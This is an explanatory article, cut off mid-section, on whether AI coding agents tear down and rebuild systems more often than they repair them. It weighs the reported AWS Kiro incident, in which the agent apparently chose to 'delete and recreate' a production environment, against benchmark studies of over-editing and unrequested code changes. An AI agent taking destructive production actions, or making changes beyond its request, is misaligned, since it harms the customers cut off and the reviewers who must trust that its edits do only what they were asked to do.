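# Do AI planners prefer tearing down and rebuilding over repairing existing systems?

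## What counts as repair and what counts as replacement

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as editing files or running commands. Software companies let agents change working programs and the machines those programs run on, and managers and officials ask the same language models for plans. A planner that finds a fault in a system can repair the system or tear it down and build another. Programmers and researchers disagree about whether agents are too quick to tear systems down. In this dispute, to "prefer" rebuilding means to choose it regularly, and implies nothing about what a model wants.

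### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, use the service to track their spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times published an explanation from four people familiar with the matter, which the technology news site GeekWire reported alongside Amazon's reply. The four said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of servers, settings and permissions in which a program runs. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's fuller summary of the newspaper's report, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who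 used them, and that those engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

An AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters but called it brief and blamed user error. In a longer public statement, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role" (a role is the set of permissions an engineer works under) and argued that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. The spokesperson told The Stack, a trade publication, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

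Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) opens by saying that AWS has now confirmed the deletion, but the AWS remarks it quotes are all about permissions. AWS said the engineer was "confused" about which privileges the role carried, and would not tell the article's writer what Kiro had asked the engineer or how the engineer had answered. Amazon did call a different claim in the same newspaper report "entirely false", so its silence on the deletion is weak evidence that the deletion happened. Amazon's account is also compatible with the newspaper's, because loose permissions explain how an agent was able to delete an environment but not why it chose that plan.

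Another account gives the agent a smaller role. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, describes the event as a "CloudFormation teardown-and-replace" but gives no source. CloudFormation is an AWS tool that builds servers and databases from a written template and updates them when the template changes. An earlier column in The Register, apparently also by Quinn, is an outsider's reconstruction based on Reddit posts, comments and Amazon's statement. According to the passage quoted in LowEndBox's *The New Reality*, the user was in a production environment by mistake, and CloudFormation often tears things down and replaces them anyway. If this reconstruction is right, some of the agent's apparent preference for rebuilding comes from the tool it was using.

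Even the most damning version of the Cost Explorer case would be a single case. Showing a tendency requires knowing how often agents replace a system out of all the times they could have repaired it, and nobody has published the number of those opportunities for Kiro. Outages get into the news, but environments that an agent patched in place, or deleted and rebuilt without anyone noticing, do not. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the Cost Explorer case, but a database of incidents has no entries for uneventful repairs. There is also no human baseline, and engineers recreate environments too.

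The other Amazon incidents in the news at the time don't add to the count of replacements. The Financial Times reported an earlier disruption involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, which Amazon says occurred outside AWS. The employee it quoted described an agent resolving an issue without intervention and didn't mention a deletion. Fortune (2026) discussed the Kiro outage alongside a run of failures in Amazon's retail business. Amazon says only one of those failures involved AI tools, and Quinn summarizes it as an engineer following bad advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated documentation. The Decoder also reports Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but that statement covers mistakes of every kind, so it is only weak evidence against a preference for rebuilding.

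### Agents, harnesses, patches and test suites

Kiro consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and lets it edit files. The harness sends the model a request and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns a tool call, such as a command to read a log. The harness runs the command, in some cases only after a person approves it, and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Kiro's default of asking for authorization is part of the harness, as are any limits on the commands the harness will run.

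How destructive a product seems can therefore depend on the job it is given. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that an Amazon team built on Kiro's command-line version to diagnose alarms in live systems. The agent only read data in 96.9 percent of its tool calls. In one case it put a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do. An agent used this way will rarely delete anything, whatever its model might have proposed if given more freedom.

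When an agent changes a program, the result is a patch, which lists the lines removed and the lines added, so one can count both. Programmers check whether the new version works by running a test suite, a collection of small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A test suite doesn't measure how much of the old code remains. A one-line fix and a complete rewrite of the file can pass the same tests, so an agent scored only on tests gets no higher score for choosing the smaller change.

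### From repair to replacement

A repair removes a fault and leaves the rest of the system as it was. Refactoring restructures code in small steps without changing what it does. In a rewrite, programmers write new code to do the same job as the existing code, then discard the old code. A rewrite is one kind of replacement, which means removing a working system, rule or organization and putting a new one in its place.

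These are mostly programmers' terms, but they also apply to institutions and policies. Suppose a shop's billing program subtracts a discount twice, a hospital's booking office loses referrals, and a housing benefit stops completely once a tenant earns slightly more than a limit.

| | Billing program | Booking office | Housing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correct the line that subtracts the discount a second time | Have a clerk look for unanswered referrals each morning | Reduce the payment gradually above the limit |
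| Refactoring | Split one long function into five that produce the same bills | Regroup the clerks by ward, with the same duties overall | Merge the law and its amendments into one text that leaves every entitlement unchanged |
| Rewrite | Write the program again in another language and discard the old code | Draft the procedures from a blank page, for the same service, and discard the old manual | Pass a new statute for the same benefit and repeal the old one |
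| Replacement | Shut the program down and buy a billing service | Close the office and hire a contractor | Abolish the benefit and build public housing |

The rows are ordered by how much of the old system survives, not by how well each one fixes the fault. Refactoring by definition leaves the fault in place, so the five new functions still subtract the discount twice. A rewrite may also keep the fault if its programmers copy the old behavior faithfully.

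The rows don't follow the size of the edit either. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* describes a cloud computing version of the scale for CloudFormation. Depending on which property the user edits in a template, CloudFormation changes the running resource without disturbing it, interrupts it for a while, or builds a new resource and deletes the old one. Even changing only a database's port, the number programs use to connect to it, causes CloudFormation to replace the database. AWS advises users to copy the data beforehand and restore it to the new database afterwards.

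A guest on the podcast Talk Python described a worse example, which the guest had written about but not experienced. An AI-written change gave a database a slightly different name. Terraform, another tool that builds infrastructure from written descriptions, treated the new name as a request to delete one database and create another, and the old one was in production. The guest's rule is to confirm that a change is an update, not a delete-and-replace, before sending it. Conversely, correcting a wrong date format may mean editing forty files, but it is still a repair if everything else stays the same. Whether a change is a replacement depends on what happens to the old system, and the number of changed lines is at best a rough guide to that.

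The order of the steps also matters. CloudFormation usually creates the new resource, points the other parts of the system to it, and then deletes the old one. "Delete and recreate" suggests the opposite order, with a gap in which nothing is running. If the Financial Times's sources described Kiro's plan accurately, that order may account for some of the 13 hours. It is also slight evidence against the idea that CloudFormation was just doing its usual work.

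Whether a change counts as repair or replacement also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A mechanic who fits a new engine has replaced the engine and repaired the car. Kiro reportedly replaced an environment, but Cost Explorer came back as the same service with the same job, so one could call the episode a botched repair of the service. A claim that an agent "replaced" something is hard to assess until the person making it specifies what was replaced.

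### Four questions that people run together

Over-editing means changing more of a working program than the requested fix requires, and several benchmarks now measure it. Comparing an agent's patch with a small fix known to work shows whether the patch is larger than necessary. There seems to be some demand for smaller edits. TechTarget reported that in February 2026 Amazon gave Kiro a mode for fixing specific issues "without changing too much". An agent can over-edit without replacing anything, for example by renaming variables throughout a file when the user wanted one line corrected.

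Whether an agent removes things or only adds them is a separate question from how much it changes. To speed up a slow program, an agent might store the results of earlier calculations for the program to look up, and leave the slow calculation unchanged. The patch could be long and contain no deletions. An agent that regularly did this would have an addition bias, a tendency to improve things by adding parts and to overlook removing them. It would write large patches, as an over-editing agent does, but it would be close to the opposite of an agent that prefers to tear down and rebuild.

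A fair test of whether an agent prefers replacement needs a situation in which either repair or replacement would solve the problem and the agent has enough information to see both options. A user who asks for a program in a different language has already ruled out repair, and a server with a destroyed disk may have nothing left to repair. The Cost Explorer incident can't serve as a fair test, because no public account establishes what the engineer asked for or whether a smaller change would have worked.

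The last question is whether the choice is a mistake. Replacement bias means choosing replacement more often than its drawbacks and benefits justify, so anyone who alleges it needs an estimate of how often replacement would have been right. Rebuilding a test environment from its template can be quick and harmless, but running the same commands in production can cut off customers. According to the column in The Register, the user was in production by mistake. If so, Kiro's plan might have been ordinary for the environment the user had in mind. The outage still counts against the plan, but it counts at least as much against a setup in which neither the agent nor the engineer checked which environment they were in.

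Arguments go wrong when they use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. An agent's 600-line patch for a one-line bug shows that the agent made a large change. But the patch may have deleted very little, and it doesn't show whether the same agent would keep or scrap the whole program if asked to choose.

Three views of AI agents recur in the dispute. One is that agents rewrite too much, changing or discarding working code that a narrow fix would have kept. Another is that they mostly add code and leave the old parts in place, so systems grow. The third is that agents have made code so easy to write that rebuilding is now often the reasonable choice, and its supporters cite large programs that engineers recently rewrote with agents in days or months. These views conflict less than they seem to, since an agent could change too much when making a small fix, seldom remove a component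 unless asked, and still be a good choice for a rewrite that its users had sound reasons to want.

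## Evidence that models rewrite more than a bug fix needs

The best support for the view that agents rewrite too much comes from tests in which researchers plant the bug themselves, so they know the smallest fix in advance. They break a working program in one or two places and ask a model to repair it. They then compare the model's patch with the reference patch, which just undoes the damage. With an ordinary bug report, nobody can be sure how small the fix could have been.

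### Four hundred broken functions

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built such a test from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that come with solutions and tests. The solutions are short functions, averaging 10.4 lines of executable code, with a maximum of 34. They broke each function by applying one or two changes from a fixed list of 14 kinds, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one, swapping a plus for a minus or inserting a stray `not`. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The final set has 232 functions with one bug and 168 with two. Half of the reference patches change a single token (one unit of code, such as a name, number or operator), and none changes more than two lines.

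Each model received a description of the function's purpose, the broken code and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The instructions barred changes to the function's name, inputs and built-in description, but set no other limit on the edit. The word "complete" is a slight flaw in the prompt, because a model could read it as a request to add things.

### How to measure an unnecessary edit

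To compare two versions of a function, Zhu and colleagues count the fewest tokens someone would have to insert, delete or swap to turn one into the other, then divide by the token count of the longer version. They ignore comments and formatting. Call this distance d. It is 0 for identical versions and 1 for versions with nothing in common. The excess edit distance is then:

excess = d(model, buggy) − d(reference, buggy)

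Suppose a one-line function should compute an average price, but a planted bug has changed `return total / count` to `return total * count`. The reference patch swaps one of the line's four tokens, so d(reference, buggy) is 1/4, or 0.25. A model restores the division sign but also adds `if count == 0: return 0` before the line. The swap and the seven added tokens make eight changes in a version eleven tokens long, so d(model, buggy) is 8/11, or about 0.73. The excess is 0.73 − 0.25 = 0.48, whereas a model that only restored the division sign would score 0.

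The extra line is reasonable, since dividing by zero would crash the program and plenty of programmers would add the check. It counts as excess because fixing the bug doesn't require it, and because a reviewer now has to decide whether zero is the right average when there are no prices.

Zhu and colleagues average the excess only over repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise a model could score well by changing nothing.

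### Large edits from strong models

The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows seven of these combinations, each at the model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Repairs that pass the tests | Average excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 |
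| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 |

The average function has 110 tokens. At that length, an excess of 0.30 means changing about 35 tokens in place, or adding nearly 50, to fix a bug that needed one or two. GPT-5.5's excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 also passed the tests less often, so greater accuracy can't explain its larger edits. More reasoning made almost no difference to the excess of either model. The excess fell with each OpenAI release in the table, but GPT-5.5 still made larger edits than most rival models.

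In the most striking case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a function with an off-by-one error, although changing one line is enough to pass all five tests. The new code validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests. The researchers then gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines.

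Most repairs were much less excessive than that. In a larger run, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs on 2,000 broken versions of the same 400 functions. According to the paper, about a third of the repairs were no larger than the reference patch, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530, or 6.5 percent, had an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those, twice an even share among the five models. Over-editing was common in this test, but severe over-editing was much less common, and its frequency depended heavily on the model.

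### What the extra edits contain

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 largest repairs by what they had added or changed, without showing it which model had written them. A repair could fall into several groups. In 64 percent, the model had added defensive checks, such as input validation or fallbacks for missing data. In 63 percent, it had solved the task again with a different approach instead of patching the existing solution. About a third changed the function's return value or side effects, and about a quarter added features such as extra plots. Five models independently labeled a sample and agreed well on most groups, but only moderately on changes to a function's outputs.

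Of the two biggest groups, defensive checks leave the old code in place and add more around it, while solving the task again is a rewrite, if only of a few lines. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 had to fix a check for empty input in a function that counts fruit, and it replaced the counting code with its own dictionaries and loops. The percentages for the 530 largest repairs overstate how often either happens overall. GPT-5.5 later labeled all 8,195 passing repairs, and those labels imply that about 25 percent added defensive checks and about 14 percent solved the task again. The 14 percent is probably the study's best estimate of how often a model rewrote working code when a tiny fix would have done.

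Some of the extra changes could do damage that the tests miss. GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logged processor use as one record per line, but also changed it to save all the records as a single list at the end. The tests passed, but another program that reads the log line by line would probably stop working.

Models made the largest edits when fixing bugs in list handling and in conditions. The average excess was 0.24 for a wrong list index and 0.21 for a wrong comparison. It was highest, at 0.35, for a shifted boundary in a slice (a stretch of a list), although only 3 of the 400 main tasks have such bugs. Models fixed 87 percent of the slice bugs, so difficulty doesn't explain that result. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models take a one-token error of this kind as a sign of a deeper problem, such as a missing input check, and then treat the surrounding code as unreliable. The study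 doesn't test that explanation directly.

### Checking the metric against programmers

A token count could give good repairs a bad score, so Zhu and colleagues ran two human checks. In the first, three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote each one. Where a majority preferred one repair, the one they found easier to review had the lower excess in 94.8 percent of cases, and the one they found more faithful to the original code had the lower excess in 96.9 percent. The programmers were acquaintances of the researchers, but they weren't shown the scores.

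In the second check, one person examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives to the reference patch and 4 were unclear. The valid alternatives made up 18 percent of the cases the reviewer could decide. A large excess is therefore good evidence of over-editing on average, but it doesn't prove over-editing in any single case.

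### The Precise Debugging Benchmark

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (April 2026) counts lines instead of tokens. Its researchers had three language models plant one-line bugs in working Python programs, kept the bugs that made the tests fail, and combined up to four in one program. They then asked nine models to repair the programs and, unlike Zhu, Lim and Kan, told every model to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits.

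Each patch gets two scores. Bug-level recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. A bug counts as fixed if the program passes its tests when the model's edit for that bug is combined with the reference fixes for the others. Edit-level precision is the share of the model's changed lines that were necessary. The necessary lines are the smallest run of lines within each successful edit that still passes the tests, and this run may be up to two lines longer than the reference fix. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both but changes ten lines, recall is 100 percent and precision is 20 percent.

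GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1 percent of programs, but its precision was 39.7 percent, meaning about three in five of the lines it changed didn't need changing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of the nine models, 79.0 percent, and a precision of 45.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often as GPT-5.1-Codex and had the highest precision, 71.8 percent.

The headline precision figures are somewhat low because the researchers first removed 1,838 programs on which at least seven of the nine models were perfect. With those programs put back, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision rises to 50.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 78.1 percent, but the models' ranking stays the same.

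The paper reports that, among patches that fixed every bug and passed the tests but also changed unnecessary lines, only 7.8 percent were complete rewrites. This is the relevant figure for whether models would rather start over, and it supports a milder description than the paper's own, which is that low-precision models regenerate programs instead of debugging them. Two thirds of the patches altered correct code alongside the fix, typically by renaming variables, reordering statements or adjusting unrelated logic. Another 9.8 percent added redundant checks, and 1.9 percent fixed bugs that the reference solution had missed.

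Unnecessary edits may also hide errors. The researchers took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four. Average precision was 25 percent for the rejected patches and 45 percent for the accepted ones, but four rejections are too few to support a conclusion.

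Newer models did better but did not close the gap. On 484 programs with longer bugs, some in files from real projects, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 77.8 percent and GPT-5.5 had 60.9 percent, although GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often. Zhu, Lim and Kan ranked the two models the same way by edit size, using a different metric and different bugs, so the contrast is unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark. A third team, Ke, Zhang and colleagues, also reports in *QiMeng-PRepair* that excessive edits overwrite correct code.

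*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) extended the results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026. Its team overlaps with the benchmark's, so this is more an update than an independent check. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 86.1 percent of 1,205 programs from the benchmark, with a precision of 61.5 percent. Its patches averaged only 4.1 changed lines, so an imprecise patch to a one-line bug can still be short enough to read in a few seconds.

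### Code that needed no repair

Zhan and colleagues gave models 1,512 correct programs, which needed no changes, and falsely told them that the code contained errors. GPT-5.6 Sol returned 48 percent of the programs unchanged and broke 9 percent. Some of the edits may reflect obedience to the user rather than a habit of editing.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues ran a fairer test with real software in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). They took 200 bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the developers' fix for each, and then gave the report to an agent without mentioning the fix. The agents had tools, a working copy of the project and a change history with the fix as its latest entry. They still changed code in 35 to 65 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and harness, not counting edits to tests, comments and documentation. In many cases the agent had never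 tried to reproduce the bug.

Gloaguen and colleagues call this an "action bias", but another of their results casts some doubt on that label. In 150 tasks where they had put a wrong or incomplete fix in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when the code was already correct. Whether the agent made an edit had little to do with whether the program was broken. Poor checking explains that pattern better than a general tendency to do too much, though unneeded edits waste reviewers' time either way.

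### Short functions and planted bugs

The planted-bug tests are strong evidence only about small repairs. Rewriting a ten-line function takes a model almost no effort, and someone can check the result quickly. The main tests also had models write out the whole corrected function in one reply, so altering a neighboring line took no extra effort, whereas an agent with an editing tool can send just the change. But this format doesn't fully explain the excess rewriting. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a sample of 500 programs and found that the agent's precision was only about 50 percent.

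Planted bugs also differ from real ones in that the rest of the function is known to be correct. A programmer who finds one mistake in real code has some reason to suspect others nearby. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's setup, models also couldn't see the tests, so they had to guess how robust the function should be. The benchmark's researchers tried to show that their bugs look natural by mixing 100 of them with 100 from an older collection called DebugBench, and experienced programmers could not reliably tell them apart. But the paper calls DebugBench synthetic, so the comparison shows little about real bugs.

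The kind of planted bug also matters. In an early pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models scored at least 90 percent on both pass rate and precision when the bugs were made with simple rules. Zhu, Lim and Kan also used simple rules to make their bugs, yet the models they tested over-edited substantially. The most likely reason for the difference is the prompt. The benchmark's models were told to keep edits small, and Zhu, Lim and Kan found that a similar request reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. Training can reduce it too. So much of the measured excess seems to be a default that people can change, and a user who gives careful instructions may see far less of it.

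Neither team asked programmers to fix the same broken functions, so the reference patch stands in for a human baseline. That sets a demanding standard, because the reference patch is the smallest possible fix and people don't always find it either. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) accepts the finding for single functions, but it also compares models with developers on patches to whole repositories and reports that 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did.

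## Evidence that agents mostly add, and that most of their code is needed

Tests on single functions don't show how much agents change when they fix real bugs in large projects. Researchers usually study that with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a report and a copy of the project, and it succeeds if its patch makes the tests for the bug pass without breaking other tests. A developer has already fixed each bug, so researchers can compare the agent's patch with the developer's. The agents' patches are larger, but much of what they add is tests, and their code is roughly as necessary as the developers' code.

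### Patches twice as large

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' patches with the successful patches of 28 systems, collected from the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2025. For each bug, it divides the number of lines the system added or deleted by the number in the developer's patch, then averages these ratios for each system. By this measure, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers. The median excess was 122 percent for changed lines and 13 percent for edited files. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in five agents running on older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

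Luo and colleagues also subtracted deleted lines from added lines, which better measures whether agents tear down or add. The median system's net growth was 81 percent above the developers', and 25 of the 28 systems exceeded the developers. A system that mainly replaced old lines with new ones would have a large total of changed lines but a small net change. Most systems don't fit that description, though a few do, such as SWE-Exp, which changed 65 percent more lines than the developers but had only 10 percent more net growth. The net figures are rougher than the totals because when a developer's fix adds about as many lines as it deletes, the percentage is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero.

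Leftover tests and scripts explain the most extreme cases. One system changed an average of 15,143 percent more lines than the developers, and 320 of its 341 successful patches included edits to tests or to scripts for reproducing the bug. But the median system had such edits in only seven patches. Trae, which fixed the most bugs, had none and still changed 98 percent more lines than the developers. Patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems were on average 223 percent larger than the developers', compared with 118 percent for the 12 lowest-ranked.

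Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured patch length in *Position*, an essay on how research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. They first dropped new files, changes to tests and everything not written in Python, then divided the length of what was left by the length of the developer's patch, in characters. They call this ratio patch bloat. For every model, more than 15 percent of successful patches were over one and a half times as long as the developer's. Both this share and the average ratio were higher for models released later, but the average ratio was only weakly related to how many bugs a model fixed.

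Two language models then labeled the causes. Both found wordy code, such as needless intermediate variables, in about 60 percent of the longer patches, and changes beyond the request in 50 to 65 percent. They were instructed to assume that the developer's patch was the "minimal, optimal solution", which made it hard for them to count any extra line as justified.

An average of ratios also gives small fixes as much weight as large ones. Suppose a developer fixed one bug by changing 2 lines and another by changing 100, and an agent changed 6 and 80. The agent's ratios are 3 and 0.8, which average 1.9, so its patches look almost twice as large as the developer's. Yet the agent changed fewer lines in total, 86 compared with 102. Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both averaged ratios, so their figures could come from agents whose small fixes are longer than developers' but whose large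 fixes are shorter.

### Reverting one block at a time

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft tested whether the extra lines do anything by removing them. They gathered 7,660 trajectories, or records of an agent's actions on a task, in which one of 18 models had solved the task using GitHub's Copilot harness. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that involve adding new features in five programming languages.

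They split each patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block. They restored one block to its old state, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the benchmark's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed. If every test passed, it was unneeded. They then put the block back and tried the next one. The necessity of a patch's code is:

necessity = needed code blocks ÷ all code blocks

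In the paper's example, a function called `parse_date` crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An agent submits four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed variable and a logging line. The test fails without the fix but still passes if any one of the other three is removed, so the necessity is 1/4.

Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer. Counting only code, without documentation, comments or formatting, the median model changed 0.86 times as many. The ratio is 2.33 when the agents' tests are included, but that comparison is unfair to the agents because it leaves out the developer's tests.

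Goel, Steenhoek and Hu then sorted what they call extra edits, which are all edits to test files plus any other blocks that the benchmark's tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 percent were tests, 21 percent code, 13 percent documentation and 5 percent comments or formatting. The share for tests depends partly on the definition, which counts every test edit as extra, however useful. The tests do seem useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks, the agents' tests caught 68 percent, the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46 percent, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77 percent. But in patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 38 percent of the test blocks referred to names that only the unneeded code used.

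Average necessity was 0.887 for the agents and 0.864 for the developers, which means that about 11 percent of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded. These averages are inflated for both groups because a patch with a single code block automatically scores 1, since removing the block brings back the bug. Half of the developers' patches have only one block. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, the unneeded share is about 26 percent for agents and 33 percent for developers, so the agents still do slightly better.

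The method can miss unnecessary rewriting. If an agent rewrites a whole function in one stretch, the method treats the new function as a single block. Removing that block brings back the bug, so the whole rewrite counts as needed even if changing one line would have been enough. But wholesale rewriting would also make the agents' changes much larger than the developers', and most models' changes were smaller. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Gemini Flash models. The Gemini models changed about a third more code than the developers and had a necessity between 0.77 and 0.79. These results also show no clear sign of the growth that Wang and colleagues measured. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 1.15 times as much code as the developers and its successor, Haiku 5.5, only 0.81 times as much. The ratio for the Gemini Flash models barely changed over three releases.

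### A stricter check

A block can matter even if no test exercises it, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write probes, short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs and print the results. They ran the probes on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block and on the developer's version. Of the 3,559 supposedly unneeded agent blocks that they could probe, 89 percent changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the bug report. Reviewers therefore cannot safely ignore most of this code.

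For 35 percent of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block did something the developer had also wanted but the tests didn't check. For 45 percent, it behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something the developer had left alone. How the agents compare with the developers depends on which of these blocks count as needed.

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
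|---|---|---|
| a benchmark test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| a test fails, or the developer's version has the same behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| a test fails, or removing it changes any probe's result | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the middle rule, agents go from leading developers by 2.3 percentage points to trailing them by 4.5. Twelve of the 18 models fall below the developers and none rises above them. This rule favors developers, though, because it compares a developer's block with the developer's own patch, so any effect the block has counts as correct. The bottom rule treats agents and developers alike but is very lenient, because it would count a feature nobody asked for as needed. The safest reading is that agents leave little useless code in their bug fixes and add a moderate amount of behavior that nobody requested.

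The longer DeepSWE tasks give less support to the view that the extra material is harmless, because code made up 58 percent of the extra edits and tests only 26 percent. Agents still matched the developers on average, with a necessity of 0.797 against 0.785, but the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code. The correlation between solve rate and necessity was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68 percent of the tasks with a necessity of 0.77, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50 percent with 0.87. Adjusting for which tasks each model solved weakens the correlation only to −0.52. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation was close to zero, so the problem may appear only when an agent has a lot to build. If so, it won't necessarily go away as models improve.

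### Additions and deletions in real projects

Researchers choose the tasks in benchmarks, whereas pull requests show the work agents do on actual projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. Their effect sizes imply that, leaving ties aside, a random human pull request deletes more lines than a random agent one about 72 percent of the time and adds more lines about 64 percent of the time. Agents tended to add fewer lines and, especially, delete fewer, which doesn't fit the picture of bloated patches.

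The size of agents' changes varies between samples. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), agents' pull requests added twice as many lines as people's (48 versus 24) and deleted about as many (7 versus 8). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports no uniform difference in size. Copilot's changes were smaller than people's, and the gap was negligible for several other agents. So it is unclear whether agents add more than people in absolute terms, but the evidence that they delete no more is more consistent.

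Such comparisons can mistake differences between projects for differences between agents and people. To avoid this, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares changes of equal size within the same project. It covers 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects that had merged pull requests both with and without an agent's involvement, and it looks only at tests. Pull requests involving an agent had 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds of adding tests, 24 to 30 percent lower odds of modifying existing tests, and 23 to 49 percent lower odds of deleting tests.

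This is the best-controlled evidence that agents lean toward adding. Milanese and colleagues point out that writing a new test requires little knowledge of the old ones, whereas changing or deleting a test requires understanding what it checks. People also worked on these pull requests and decided what to give to an agent, so some of the difference may come from how teams divide the work.

Studies limited to merged changes probably understate how much agents add. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that deletions made up 26 percent of the changed lines in the fixes that maintainers merged but only 15 percent in those they rejected. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that more than nine in ten of the functions and classes introduced by agents remained, though agents' code was removed more often and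 sooner than people's. The share that later disappeared was 7.3 percent for agents and 4.1 percent for people, and the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's.

### Addition bias

People also tend to add. In experiments Adams and colleagues published in 2021, participants steadied a Lego structure, improved a miniature golf course, made a grid symmetrical or rewrote a summary. They often added parts even when taking something away was simpler and needed fewer steps. The tendency was stronger when participants were told to improve a design than when they were told to make it worse. Other researchers later repeated three of the eight experiments and found the bias again.

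*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) describes these experiments and reports similar tests on the language models of the time. In one, a model had to turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Adding an "a" gives "abba", and removing the "a" gives "bb". Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a letter every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5 percent of its correct answers. In another test, a model had to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 76 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98 percent of its answers.

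These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are two years old and were answering puzzles in a sentence, without tools or a program to maintain. Both answers to each puzzle are acceptable, so a model can have a habit of adding without making a mistake. The wording of the tower question may also have mattered, because a model could take "the fewest number of pieces" as a hint to remove one. Llama's answers show that even in 2024 the habit depended on the model and the task.

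It is also uncertain whether addition bias explains why coding agents mostly add code. Deleting code can easily break an existing test, while adding a check or function usually doesn't. Developers who train and score agents on whether tests pass may therefore encourage additions even without a bias in the training text.

### New code beside the old

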